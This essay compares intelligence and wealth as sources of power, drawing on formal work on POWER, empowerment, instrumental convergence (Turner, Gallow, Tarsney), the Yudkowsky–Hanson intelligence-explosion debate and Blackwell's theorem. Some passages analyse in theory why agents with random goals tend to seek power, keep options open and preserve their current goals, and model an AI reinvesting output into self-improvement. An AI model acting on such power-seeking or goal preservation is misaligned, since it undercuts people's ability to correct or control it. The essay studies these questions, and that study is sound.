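Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to outcome A, and the right branch leads to a choice between B and C. Take any goal, such as one that gives these outcomes rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and shuffle the rewards in every possible way.

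| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Four of the six shuffles favour the right branch, and two favour the left. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any shuffle that favours left into one that favours right, because the highest reward moves from A to B. Different shuffles remain different after the swap, so at least as many shuffles favour right as left. This holds for any rewards, not just 3, 2 and 1, though some sets of rewards produce a tie.

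In this sense, a claim holds for most goals if it wins or draws such a vote whatever the starting goal. Turner and colleagues prove that a state wins or draws the vote on POWER against another state if its possible futures contain a copy of the other's. A copy has the same pattern of possible visits, including their timing, once the states are relabeled. Having more outcomes isn't always enough, because some may take longer to reach.

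In their *Pac-Man* example, a player who moves towards a ghost and dies ends the game in one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other lasting situations open. For an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the real scoring system. Money can similarly keep outcomes within reach that would otherwise be lost.

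### Empowerment counts outcomes instead of goals

An older measure, *empowerment*, does without goals altogether. Christoph Salge and his co-authors define it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes *n* steps later. Mutual information is the number of bits that the later observations reveal about the actions. If chance plays no role, this is simply

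empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in *n* steps)

One reachable state gives 0 bits of empowerment, two give 1 bit and four give 2. Each doubling of the options adds another bit, whereas POWER under uniform random goals levels off below 1. The fortune that raised the number of outcomes from a thousand to a million would add about 10 bits, as much as going from one outcome to a thousand.

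Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose *n*. In one of their examples, the answer depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so looking further ahead never settles it. They also object that empowerment can miss control over what happens on the way. Suppose the traveller wants supper and then a bed, in a town with two restaurants and two hotels. In one version of the town, each restaurant is next to a different hotel, and she has to sleep next to the restaurant she chose. In another, she can go from either restaurant to either hotel. Her empowerment is 1 bit at each stage in both versions, because both offer two places for supper and two for the night.

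But she does better when she can combine restaurants and hotels freely. If each has an independent random value between 0 and 1, she can expect a total of 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33, compared with about 1.23 when she has to choose a pair. Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by looking at whole sequences of states. But even a repaired version would not measure how much an option is worth to someone with a particular goal.

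### What the count takes for granted

The n/(n+1) formula depends on how we draw the goals. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and each goal gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. An agent that can reach *n* outcomes then has a POWER of *n*/1,000, so the hundredth option adds as much as the second. Now suppose each goal gives 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others. One option then gives a POWER of 0.999, a second raises it to 1, and further options add nothing. A fortune that opens up thousands of possibilities is therefore worth a great deal to people with very specific wishes and almost nothing to people who are easily pleased. In an extreme case from Turner and colleagues, the only goal is to be in one particular state, so that state has the highest POWER even if the agent can never leave it.

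Counting shuffles avoids choosing a distribution but treats every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be far more likely than others in practice. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

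The same problem arises with the traveller's extra 60 euros. There are six ways to rank the bench, the guesthouse and the hotel from best to worst, and only two put the hotel first. By this count, the money helps with a third of her possible goals and makes no difference to the rest. But two of the six rankings put the station bench first, and few people have such a goal. If we asked actual travellers and nearly all preferred the hotel, the share of goals that the money helps with would rise to nearly 100%.

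The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is the best choice under most shuffles. He suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and treat them accordingly. If so, we can't learn much about what the agent would prefer by counting states. If the hotel has 50 nearly identical rooms and we count each as a separate outcome, the traveller's POWER with 100 euros rises from 3/4 to 52/53, or about 0.98, even though the money buys exactly what it did before.

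The best path doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER, either. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between states with POWER of 3/4 and 2/3, where moving to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of uniform random goals. Similarly, suppose a short road leads to villages A and B, and a long road leads to A, B and C. A patient traveller who hasn't yet learned her goal keeps more options open by taking the long road. But once she knows where she wants to go, she should take it only if she prefers C, since the short road gets her to A or B sooner. POWER measures how good the best outcome is on average, not how many goals favour a route.

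### Goals that include how one gets there

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out. The values are independent, and each has a distribution symmetric around the same mean. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

This need not contradict the result about most goals, because the two results treat outcomes differently. Turner and colleagues' examples compare which states an agent can reach. Gallow wants to allow for desires about everything that differs between two acts, including the choice itself. For example, someone might care about getting a bed without paying much for it.

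Suppose Sia takes the traveller's place. With 40 euros, she can end up on the bench with 40 euros or in the guesthouse with 5. With 100 euros, she can end up on the bench with 100, in the guesthouse with 65 or in the hotel with 10. If her desires distinguish all five outcomes and give them independent random values, her favourite is one of the three available with 100 euros 60% of the time. The extra money therefore helps with 60% of her possible goals and leaves her worse off with the other 40%. When only the place counted, it helped with a third of her possible goals and harmed none. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average gain is 1/12 in both cases. So how we describe outcomes can change how many goals money helps with, even when it doesn't change the average gain.

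If Sia can throw away 60 euros with no downside, she can still reach the outcomes open to someone with 40, so the extra money doesn't harm her. Rawls made this point about refusing a larger share. The argument fails if she minds having thrown money away, or if other people have already treated her differently because she was rich. Gallow mentions drawbacks of this kind. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and having more options than others can cause resentment.

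Gallow does find some tendencies, even with random desires. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If act *a* leads to outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of the act's expected value is

σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

The spread of an act's value is σ if the act has one certain outcome and σ/2 if it has four equally likely outcomes, because high and low outcome values partly cancel. Suppose Sia can choose one certain act or either of two acts that each have four equally likely outcomes of their own. The certain act's value is more often extreme, so it is the best option about 40% of the time, compared with 30% for each of the others, and it is also the worst option more often.

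Sia is also more likely to keep choices open. If she can take a prize today or wait and choose among many later ones, a random goal is unlikely to favour today's prize over all the rest. But keeping choices open doesn't always keep her safe. Suppose she can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again whenever she survives. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing gives her more possible choices later.

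In many simple cases, Sia will also prefer to keep her present desires, because with different desires she would choose differently later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this, arguing that an agent doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has just by giving up a goal.

Gallow finds no similar tendency towards acquiring resources or enhancing one's own mind. He suggests that cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. These findings are about which acts she is likely to choose, but Gallow also finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be valuable for her to have.

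### Sets of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a part of Bostrom's thesis that survives this criticism. He describes an agent's situation by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. His assumptions about random goals are weaker than Gallow's. He assumes that shuffling the utilities among outcomes doesn't change how likely that assignment of utilities is, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

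In the simplest sense, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with a random goal is then more likely to choose it than the other, but may be indifferent between them. In a stricter sense, the additional lotteries must extend the old set in every direction. Whatever lottery an agent would have chosen before, it can now shift a little more probability towards an outcome it prefers, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the larger set.

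Tarsney thinks that money can give power in the stricter sense if it makes an agent better at pursuing any goal, although he admits this involves "quite a bit of idealization". It is an idealization because no amount of money changes the traveller's chances on the uninhabited island. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney includes information that an agent gets by improving its own mind and learning more from the same evidence. Both money and at least one part of intelligence therefore count as power, but this only shows that each is better to have than to lack, not which of the two is better.

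Gallow warned that calling power useful is trivial if power simply means being able to pursue one's ends without drawbacks. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents would accept some drawbacks. If a situation gives more power in the stricter sense, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. How small the risk has to be depends on the agent's goals.

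Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Turner and colleagues ask only whether the larger set would contain the smaller one after relabelling the outcomes, but this gives weaker results. In an example of Tarsney's, the upper path leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the lower path lets the agent choose either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the upper path's lottery, the lower path offers that lottery and one more. But a random agent is equally likely to go up or down, because it should go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The lower path's extra option doesn't change this, since it is useless to agents that prefer outcome 1.

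Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer, unless we assume more about the goals. His proof compares two kinds of power. An agent with the first can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. An agent with the second can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the results are as follows.

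| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Triple one outcome's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Independent uniform values from 0 to 1 (average) | about 0.55 | about 0.57 |

An agent that is easy to please should prefer the power to rule out a disaster, while one that is hard to please should prefer the power to pursue a rare success. Suppose 1,000 euros mainly protected the traveller from the worst nights, while better reasoning mainly helped her find the best ones. The money would then help her more if she only wanted to avoid the bench, and the reasoning would help her more if she wanted one particular room. If instead money bought that room and reasoning kept her off the bench, the answer would be reversed.

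The ranking problem disappears when one situation gives an agent *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No goal is better served by having less. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive to an agent that can get it easily and safely. But in a world of many competing agents, like ours, even the most powerful people are far from having it. Seeking power can also be risky or rule out things a person wants, such as a quiet private life.

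One person can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. If every stranded traveller at the station received an extra 60 euros but the hotel had only one room left, still only one of them would get a bed there.

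## How ability and money work together

Money helps its owner only when what she wants is for sale, other people accept the money, and something stops them from taking it. The traveller's extra 60 euros won't get her a room if another guest has just taken the hotel's last one, if the night porter refuses cash, or if someone robs her on the way from the platform.

The dates MichaelA gave for the usefulness of a billion dollars reflect these conditions. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* adds a second limit, around the year 3000, to the earlier one of about 1700. After 3000, the money would probably be useless again, whereas intelligence would probably still help. The earlier limit has more to do with dollars than with wealth. An innkeeper in 1500 would have refused a dollar bill but taken gold, and a chest of gold would have bought land, servants and soldiers in much of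 the world. But it couldn't have bought things that hadn't been invented yet. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in Europe, died of an infection in 1836, about a century before doctors had antibiotics. The later limit is a guess about whether people will still trade in a thousand years, and in what currency.

Keeping money also depends on other people. Where anyone can take the traveller's purse, carrying 1,000 euros may help her less than carrying 50, because the larger sum makes her a more attractive target for robbers. A fortune can also lose its value while it sits in the bank, as German savers' deposits did in the inflation of 1923. And some things stop being useful when they are for sale. If a university sold its degrees to anyone who could pay, employers would soon ignore them.

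Ability, too, helps only under certain conditions. Better reasoning needs a pattern to find, so it didn't help in choosing a route when every arrangement of full and free guesthouses was equally likely. It also needs time to think and at least two options that differ. As Sen's objection to Rawls showed, what a sum of money achieves depends on who has it, and people differ in how well they choose.

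### Power for agents that make mistakes

Standard POWER can't capture this difference because it assumes the agent makes optimal decisions. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy picks the winning ticket, so anyone who can afford a ticket counts as able to win, which is not what people mean by power.

In their version for limited agents, pol is a rule that takes a goal *R* and returns the policy that the agent would follow if it had that goal, which is roughly the best policy it knows. Without discounting, so that only the average reward in the long run matters,

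POWER(*s*, pol) = average over goals *R* of (long-run reward per round from state *s* under pol(*R*))

Ability enters this formula through pol, and wealth is part of *s*. We find the gain from ability by changing pol while keeping *s* fixed, and the gain from money by changing the wealth in *s* while keeping pol fixed. Lottery winners come close to the second case, since their wealth changes while their ability stays the same.

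Turner and colleagues' example has five end states, where an agent stays for good once it arrives. At the start, half of the possible actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, one to end state 4, and all the others to end state 5. The number of possible actions is 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so an agent has practically no chance of finding end states 3 and 4 by trial and error.

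If we again draw the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* beds has an average reward of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). A random agent knows nothing about the place, so its choice of bed doesn't depend on its goal, and it averages 1/2. A partly informed agent knows how to reach beds 1, 2 and 5, so it takes the best of those three and averages 3/4. An optimal agent takes the best of all five and averages 5/6.

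We can score the two intermediate states the same way. On the left, the partly informed agent and the optimal agent know how to reach both beds, so each scores 2/3. On the right, the partly informed agent can reach only bed 5 and scores 1/2, while the optimal agent can reach three beds and scores 3/4.

| State | Random agent | Partly informed agent | Optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (five beds) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
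| Left (two beds, easy to find) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right (three beds, two nearly impossible to find) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The right-hand state has more beds, but only the optimal agent does better there than on the left. The partly informed agent does worse, because beds it can't find add nothing to its score. The value of ability also depends on the state. Going from partly informed to optimal adds 1/4 on the right, 1/12 at the start and nothing on the left, where there is nothing more to know.

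To see what extra wealth adds, it is better to compare the left-hand state with the start, which offers the same two beds and three more. Moving from left to right isn't quite like receiving a fortune, because the agent gives up beds 1 and 2. The three extra beds at the start add nothing for the random agent, 1/12 for the partly informed agent and 1/6 for the optimal agent.

The random agent gains nothing only because all the beds are equally good on average. In practice, money often adds options that most people like better than the ones they already had. Suppose the traveller values the bench at 0, the guesthouse at 0.8 and the hotel at 1, and picks at random among the places she can afford. With 40 euros she can choose between the bench and the guesthouse, and she averages 0.4. With 100 euros she can also choose the hotel, and her average rises to 0.6. Someone who always chooses the best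 place would go from 0.8 to 1. The extra 60 euros add 0.2 in both cases, so money can help even someone who chooses at random if it buys better options rather than just more options.

### When one asset replaces the other

Economists call two inputs *complements* if having more of one makes the other more useful, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less useful. To see which they are in a given case, we can calculate

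interaction = gain from both assets − gain from ability alone − gain from money alone

Two advantages are complements when their interaction is positive. A partly informed agent in the left-hand state gains nothing from learning the way to beds 3 and 4 if it stays there. It gains 1/12 from moving to the start alone and 1/6 from doing both. The interaction is 1/6 − 0 − 1/12 = 1/12, so knowledge and a better position are complements in this case.

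Money and ability were substitutes in the town where guesthouses fill up from the station outwards. Starting at the far end raised the traveller's chance of a room from 1/4 to 3/4, and so did having two more fares. Having both also gave a chance of 3/4. The interaction is the gain from having both minus the gains from having each alone, or 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2.

When intelligence and wealth interact, there is no straightforward way to divide the credit for a success between them. In the town, either asset alone is enough to produce the whole improvement, so giving both full credit would count it twice. In the example with the beds, knowledge alone gains the agent nothing, but once the agent has moved, knowledge adds half of the combined gain. A claim such as "60% of her success is due to her intelligence" therefore needs a rule for dividing the part that depends on both.

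### Dividing by the resources used

One might try to separate ability from resources by dividing optimization power by the resources used, as MIRI's definition of intelligence does. Yudkowsky had also suggested this, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he quotes Hanson's objection that it "makes little sense".

A simple production function, of the kind that Hanson recommended instead, shows what is wrong with dividing. Suppose that

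score = √(ability × money)

Ann has an ability of 4 and 100 euros, so she scores 20, or 0.2 per euro. If someone gives her another 300 euros, she scores 40, or 0.1 per euro. If score per euro measured intelligence, the extra money would have made her half as intelligent. Bea has an ability of 9 and 400 euros, so she scores 60, or 0.15 per euro. That ranks her below Ann with 100 euros, although Bea would score higher than Ann whenever they had the same amount of money.

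Yudkowsky conceded that dividing was "a very naive method". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed. His view is supported by the fact that trying a trillion outcomes at random and keeping the best gives about 40 bits, because 2^40 is about a trillion. If each try took one operation, the 40-bit mind would be no better than random guessing. Two trillion guesses would give only about 41 bits, and reaching 80 would take about a trillion trillion.

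Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson's partial derivatives were any less naive, since they too divide output by resources. They do have a different use, which is to help Ann decide whether another euro is worth earning. When she has 100 euros, one more adds about 0.1 to her score. But the figure falls to 0.05 when she has 400 euros, so it measures her intelligence no better than the ratio did. Hanson's proposal is more convincing if we describe a mind by its whole production function rather than its slope at one point.

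Yudkowsky eventually settled for the more modest idea that one mind is more intelligent than another if it performs better with the same resources. He wanted human engineers to rank above natural selection, which by his figures had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. He believed that engineers with the same resources would produce things far better than anything in biology, though nobody can run that test.

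This gives only a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Bea ranks above Ann because she scores 1.5 times as much with any given sum. Suppose Cleo scores 30 whatever her budget. She does better than Ann with 100 euros and worse with 400, so neither ranks above the other. Similarly, MC-AIXI beat simpler programs in long runs of Legg and Veness's tests but not in short ones. One commenter suggested treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence. Some pairs of states can't be ranked either. In the example with the beds, the right-hand state is better than the left for an optimal agent and worse for a partly informed one.

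Dividing by the resources used also requires adding them up. Money is easy to add up because one euro is as good as another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that information doesn't work this way. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If he draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it is unclear how much of any resource he has used.

An agent's choices could show how much each resource is worth to it, but only if we already know that it allocates its resources well. Yudkowsky discusses a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that such an agent can't gain by shifting a little of a resource from one task to another. If the traveller prefers 1,000 euros to a course in logic, the money may be more useful to her, or she may be a poor judge of what logic could do.

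Another commenter defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. Money fits this definition, but reasoning ability mostly doesn't, because the traveller can use the same judgement again tomorrow. She can't, however, get back the hours she spent thinking.

Suppose she earns 40 euros a day and needs a bed every night. A gift of 1,000 euros would cover the 50 euros she is short for the 90-euro hotel on 20 nights. If she has the habit of looking further afield, she can stay at the 35-euro guesthouse every night for as long as it stays open. A large enough fortune would never run out, though. At 1% interest a year, a billion euros would earn enough to cover the shortfall on 200,000 nights a year.

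### Is ability a single quantity?

The production function above uses one number for ability, as if it were a sum of money. In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson questions whether intelligence is a single quantity like that. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, wealth, jokes and business, and the theory itself, until he can take over the world. Hanson thinks this sounds silly because "better" mostly describes what people want, so there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it.

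Hanson argues that "intelligence" in common use means roughly "mental betterness". In his view, an intelligent person, machine or company has many useful capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all, except by removing something that holds them all back, such as a drug that makes it hard to think. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. He and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether this could happen.

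*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the ordinary concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength. People have many separate muscles, but those with strong arms tend to have strong legs, and steroids make all muscles grow. Mental abilities also correlate, so it makes sense to speak of intelligence in general. This is a good reason to keep the word, but it doesn't refute Hanson's practical point. Abilities can correlate even if nobody can raise them all together, and the effect of steroids is evidence only about muscles.

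If Hanson is right, the example with four environments overstated the benefit of ability. The improvement in reasoning added 0.1 in every environment, whereas a realistic course might add 0.3 in the exam and nothing elsewhere. That course's average gain would be 0.075, a third of the average gain from the 1,000 euros. Money is also a single quantity that its owner can spend on many of the things on Hanson's list, including health, investments and a business.

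### Turning one asset into the other

For a single night, the traveller has only the money and ability she arrived with. Over several years, she can use each to get more of the other. MichaelA called money "exchangeable" for intelligence and noted that intelligence can also bring wealth. If *v* is her score, *x* her ability and *m* her money, and *m* partly depends on *x*, then the full effect of a little more ability is

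∂*v*/∂*x* + (∂*v*/∂*m*) × (d*m*/d*x*)

The first term is the direct effect of ability, and the second is its effect through the extra money it earns. Suppose the improvement in reasoning also lets her earn another 500 euros before she arrives in the city. If 1,000 euros add 0.6 there and the gain is proportional, 500 euros add 0.3. Adding this to the direct gain of 0.1 gives a total gain from ability of 0.4.

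Money can likewise help in places where there is nothing to buy. On the uninhabited island, 1,000 euros are worthless, but a month before the voyage they could have paid for an emergency beacon. A year before the exam, they could have paid for a tutor. If she gets the money early enough, it may help in all four environments. The claim that ability works where money doesn't therefore depends on when the comparison starts. But she also needs some foresight to think of buying the beacon.

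Choosing advisers takes ability too, so money spent on advice helps more when an agent can judge expertise. In the right-hand state of Turner and colleagues' example, a guide who knows the way to beds 3 and 4 would raise the partly informed agent's score from 1/2 to 3/4. Suppose only one in five self-described guides knows the way, and the others lead their clients to bed 5. An agent that hires a guide at random then gains an average of 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, while one that can recognize a real guide gains the full 1/4, even if it doesn't know the way itself.

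Wages may not reflect everything that ability can do. Hanson, quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, says that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume, among other things, that the modest extra wages of smarter people greatly understate how productive they are at theft and AI innovation. Hanson is sceptical of the scenario. But if the assumption is true, intelligence brings people who are willing to steal much more money than it adds to their wages.

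Renting computers to run AI models is a more direct way to buy something like ability. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave each of five AI models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a computer program checked the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. Such a small difference could be luck, but over all its attempts Astra settled one of the two six times out of six and the other four times out of four. With larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, it settled three more. Adamczewski and Bloom write that "spending more finds more". But the returns were poor. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed.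 Only Astra got the extra money, so it is unclear whether the weaker models would have benefited. Others have since made faster progress. The benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

*Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* divides past progress in several fields between more resources and better use of them. For computer vision between 2012 and 2022, it attributes 60% to more computing power and data and 40% to better algorithms. For chess programs, the split is about even. This division works if the two factors multiply. When ability and money both double, √(ability × money) doubles too, and each accounts for half of the growth in its logarithm. The division doesn't work if a new algorithm only helps on large computers, because the gain then depends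 on having both the algorithm and the computers.

An agent can also reinvest what it gains. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes an AI whose output is *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is the quality of its software and *H* is its amount of hardware. The AI spends a share *A* of its output on improving its software and the rest on earning more hardware. If it starts with very little of either, the best share is

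*A* = α ÷ (α + β)

so it should put more effort into whichever has the larger exponent. How fast its output grows depends on the sum of the exponents. If α + β is 1, output grows exponentially. Below 1 it grows more slowly, and above 1 it becomes infinite within a finite time, which can't literally happen. In this model, therefore, rapid growth doesn't require that software matters more than hardware, or the reverse.

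The model assumes that the same effort always produces the same improvement, but a commenter on *The Betterness Explosion* expected each improvement to be harder than the last. Nobody knows the real exponents. Yudkowsky later wrote a 40,000-word study of the returns on investing in cognition, but its announcement, *New report*, describes it as only "some initial steps".

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

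MichaelA proposed that wealth mainly helps people carry out plans, while intelligence also helps them choose plans. If so, the two assets should have different effects on someone whose plan is harmful.

Suppose the philanthropist with the counterproductive plan wants to improve children's health but actually damages it. Let *m* be her budget, *e* her efficiency in spending it and *q* the probability that she notices the mistake and switches to a plan that works. If each euro does one unit of good under the working plan and one unit of harm under the harmful one, she can expect a result of

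*m* × *e* × (*q* − (1 − *q*)) = *m* × *e* × (2*q* − 1)

| | *m* | *e* | *q* | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | −600 |
| Twice the money | 2,000 | 1 | 0.2 | −1,200 |
| Better at carrying out plans | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −900 |
| Better at choosing plans | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 200 |
| Better at choosing plans, with twice the money | 2,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 400 |

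More money makes the result worse when *q* is below 1/2. She could refuse the extra money, as Rawls said people who don't want a larger share can do, but she believes in her plan and so has no reason to. Being better at choosing plans improves the result at any budget, and improves it more when she has more to spend.

But intelligence also makes people better at carrying out plans. If greater intelligence raises the philanthropist's *e* to 1.5 but her *q* only to 0.25, her expected result falls from −600 to −750. In that case, more intelligence does harm for the same reason that more money does. This is consistent with MichaelA's claim, which is only that increasing an agent's intelligence is *more often* good than increasing its other capabilities and resources.

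Money can also improve choices. If the philanthropist spends 200 of her 1,000 euros on a trial that raises *q* to 0.9, her expected result is 800 × 0.8 = 640, which is better than any in the table. But she will pay for a trial only if she suspects that she might be wrong. In his own example, MichaelA thinks that becoming more knowledgeable and rational is much more likely than a billion dollars to make someone prioritize existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or future. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and the change in priorities is an improvement only if those risks deserve priority.

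The harm discussed so far has been a mistake by the agent's own standards, but some agents intend harm. Money helps a poisoner buy the poison, while intelligence helps him choose a method and use it, so his victim may have more to fear from his intelligence. MichaelA distinguishes agents with bad values from well-meaning agents with bad plans, and argues that making agents with bad values more intelligent could be bad even where making them more benevolent would be good. Whether people should prefer their neighbours to become cleverer or richer therefore depends partly on how many harmful plans are honest mistakes.

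## Knowledge of particular facts, and social skill

MichaelA gives the dates of the US presidents as an example of knowledge with few uses. Knowing them probably helps in fewer situations and with fewer goals than having a billion dollars. To compare a fact with a sum of money, we need to know how much knowing the fact improves someone's decisions.

### What a fact is worth

Suppose the traveller has 40 euros and only enough time to try one place. The guesthouse across the river has a free room with probability 0.6. The last bus goes to a hostel that has a free bed with probability 0.7. Knowing nothing else, she takes the bus.

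Now suppose the ticket clerk can tell her whether the guesthouse has a room. With probability 0.6 he says yes, and she walks there and gets a bed for certain. With probability 0.4 he says no, and she takes the bus. Her chance is now 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The improvement of 0.18 is the *value of information*:

value of information = expected score if she chooses after hearing the answer − expected score if she chooses without it

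The answer "yes" makes her walk to the guesthouse instead of taking the bus, which raises her chance by 0.3. The answer "no" gains her nothing, because she would have taken the bus anyway. The average gain is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

Even a relevant fact is worth nothing if it would not change her choice. Suppose the clerk knows only whether there is a concert in town, which happens on a third of nights. The guesthouse has a room with probability 0.5 on concert nights and 0.65 on other nights, while the hostel's probability stays at 0.7. She learns something about the guesthouse from the clerk's answer, but she should take the bus to the hostel either way, so the answer's value is 0. It could even do harm if she overreacted and tried the guesthouse on nights without a concert, because her chance of finding a room on those nights would fall from 0.7 to 0.65.

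Money can also make a fact useless. If the 90-euro hotel by the station always has a room, 100 euros guarantees her a bed, and asking the clerk adds nothing to her chance of getting one. The extra 60 euros alone raise that chance by 0.3, the clerk's answer about the guesthouse alone raises it by 0.18, and both together raise it by 0.3. Money and knowledge are substitutes here, at least if she only wants a bed. If she also cared about the price, the answer would still help, because the guesthouse costs 55 euros less.

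### When one source of information is always better

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. He started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker can use it to achieve any result that the other makes possible, whatever is at stake. An experiment here can be any source whose messages depend on the truth, including a ticket clerk.

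Blackwell's theorem, which he developed in this paper and another in 1953, is that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision problem exactly when B is a *garbling* of A. Garbling a source means distorting its message by a rule that may involve chance but doesn't depend on the truth itself.

For example, suppose one clerk is right about the guesthouse 90% of the time, and someone passes on his answers over a bad telephone line that reverses one answer in eight. The listener hears the truth with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. A source that is right 80% of the time is therefore a garbling of one that is right 90% of the time. The garbled source can't be better, since anyone who hears the clerk directly could distort his answers herself. The less obvious part of the theorem is the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second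 must be a garbling of the first.

Sources can also be compared by what the listener believes after hearing them. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative source spreads the listener's possible beliefs further apart. The traveller starts with a probability of 0.6 that the guesthouse has a room. The better clerk moves this to 0.93 or 0.14, depending on his answer, while the worse source moves it only to 0.86 or 0.27.

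Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose a cautious porter always says "full" when the guesthouse is full, but says "free" only half the time when it has a room. A hopeful porter always says "free" when it has a room, but says "full" only half the time when it is full. The table shows the traveller's chance of getting a bed if she uses what she hears as well as possible.

| Chance of a bed at the hostel | No information | Cautious porter | Hopeful porter |
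|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The cautious porter is more useful when the hostel is a good alternative, because she wants to give up the hostel only for a room she is sure of, and that porter's "free" is always right. When the hostel is a poor alternative, she wants to know when the guesthouse is hopeless, so the hopeful porter, whose "full" is always right, is more useful. Neither porter's report is a garbling of the other's, so which porter is more useful depends on the buses.

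Blackwell's ranking applies the dominance measure to information, and it usually fails for the same reason that dominance fails for money and ability. For example, it can't rank a list of presidents against a list of guesthouses, because neither list contains the other's answers. Economists can rank more sources of information if they consider only some kinds of decision, such as those where higher demand always calls for a larger stock, but then they have to say which decisions count.

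### What a built-in fact adds to universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's weights do allow a comparison, and they make most facts nearly worthless. Suppose we build a fact into an agent, and let H be the set of environments where this raises its score. Total reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gain in any one environment is at most 1. The fact therefore adds at most the total weight of the environments where it helps:

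Υ(with the fact) − Υ(without it) ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ)), over all environments μ in H

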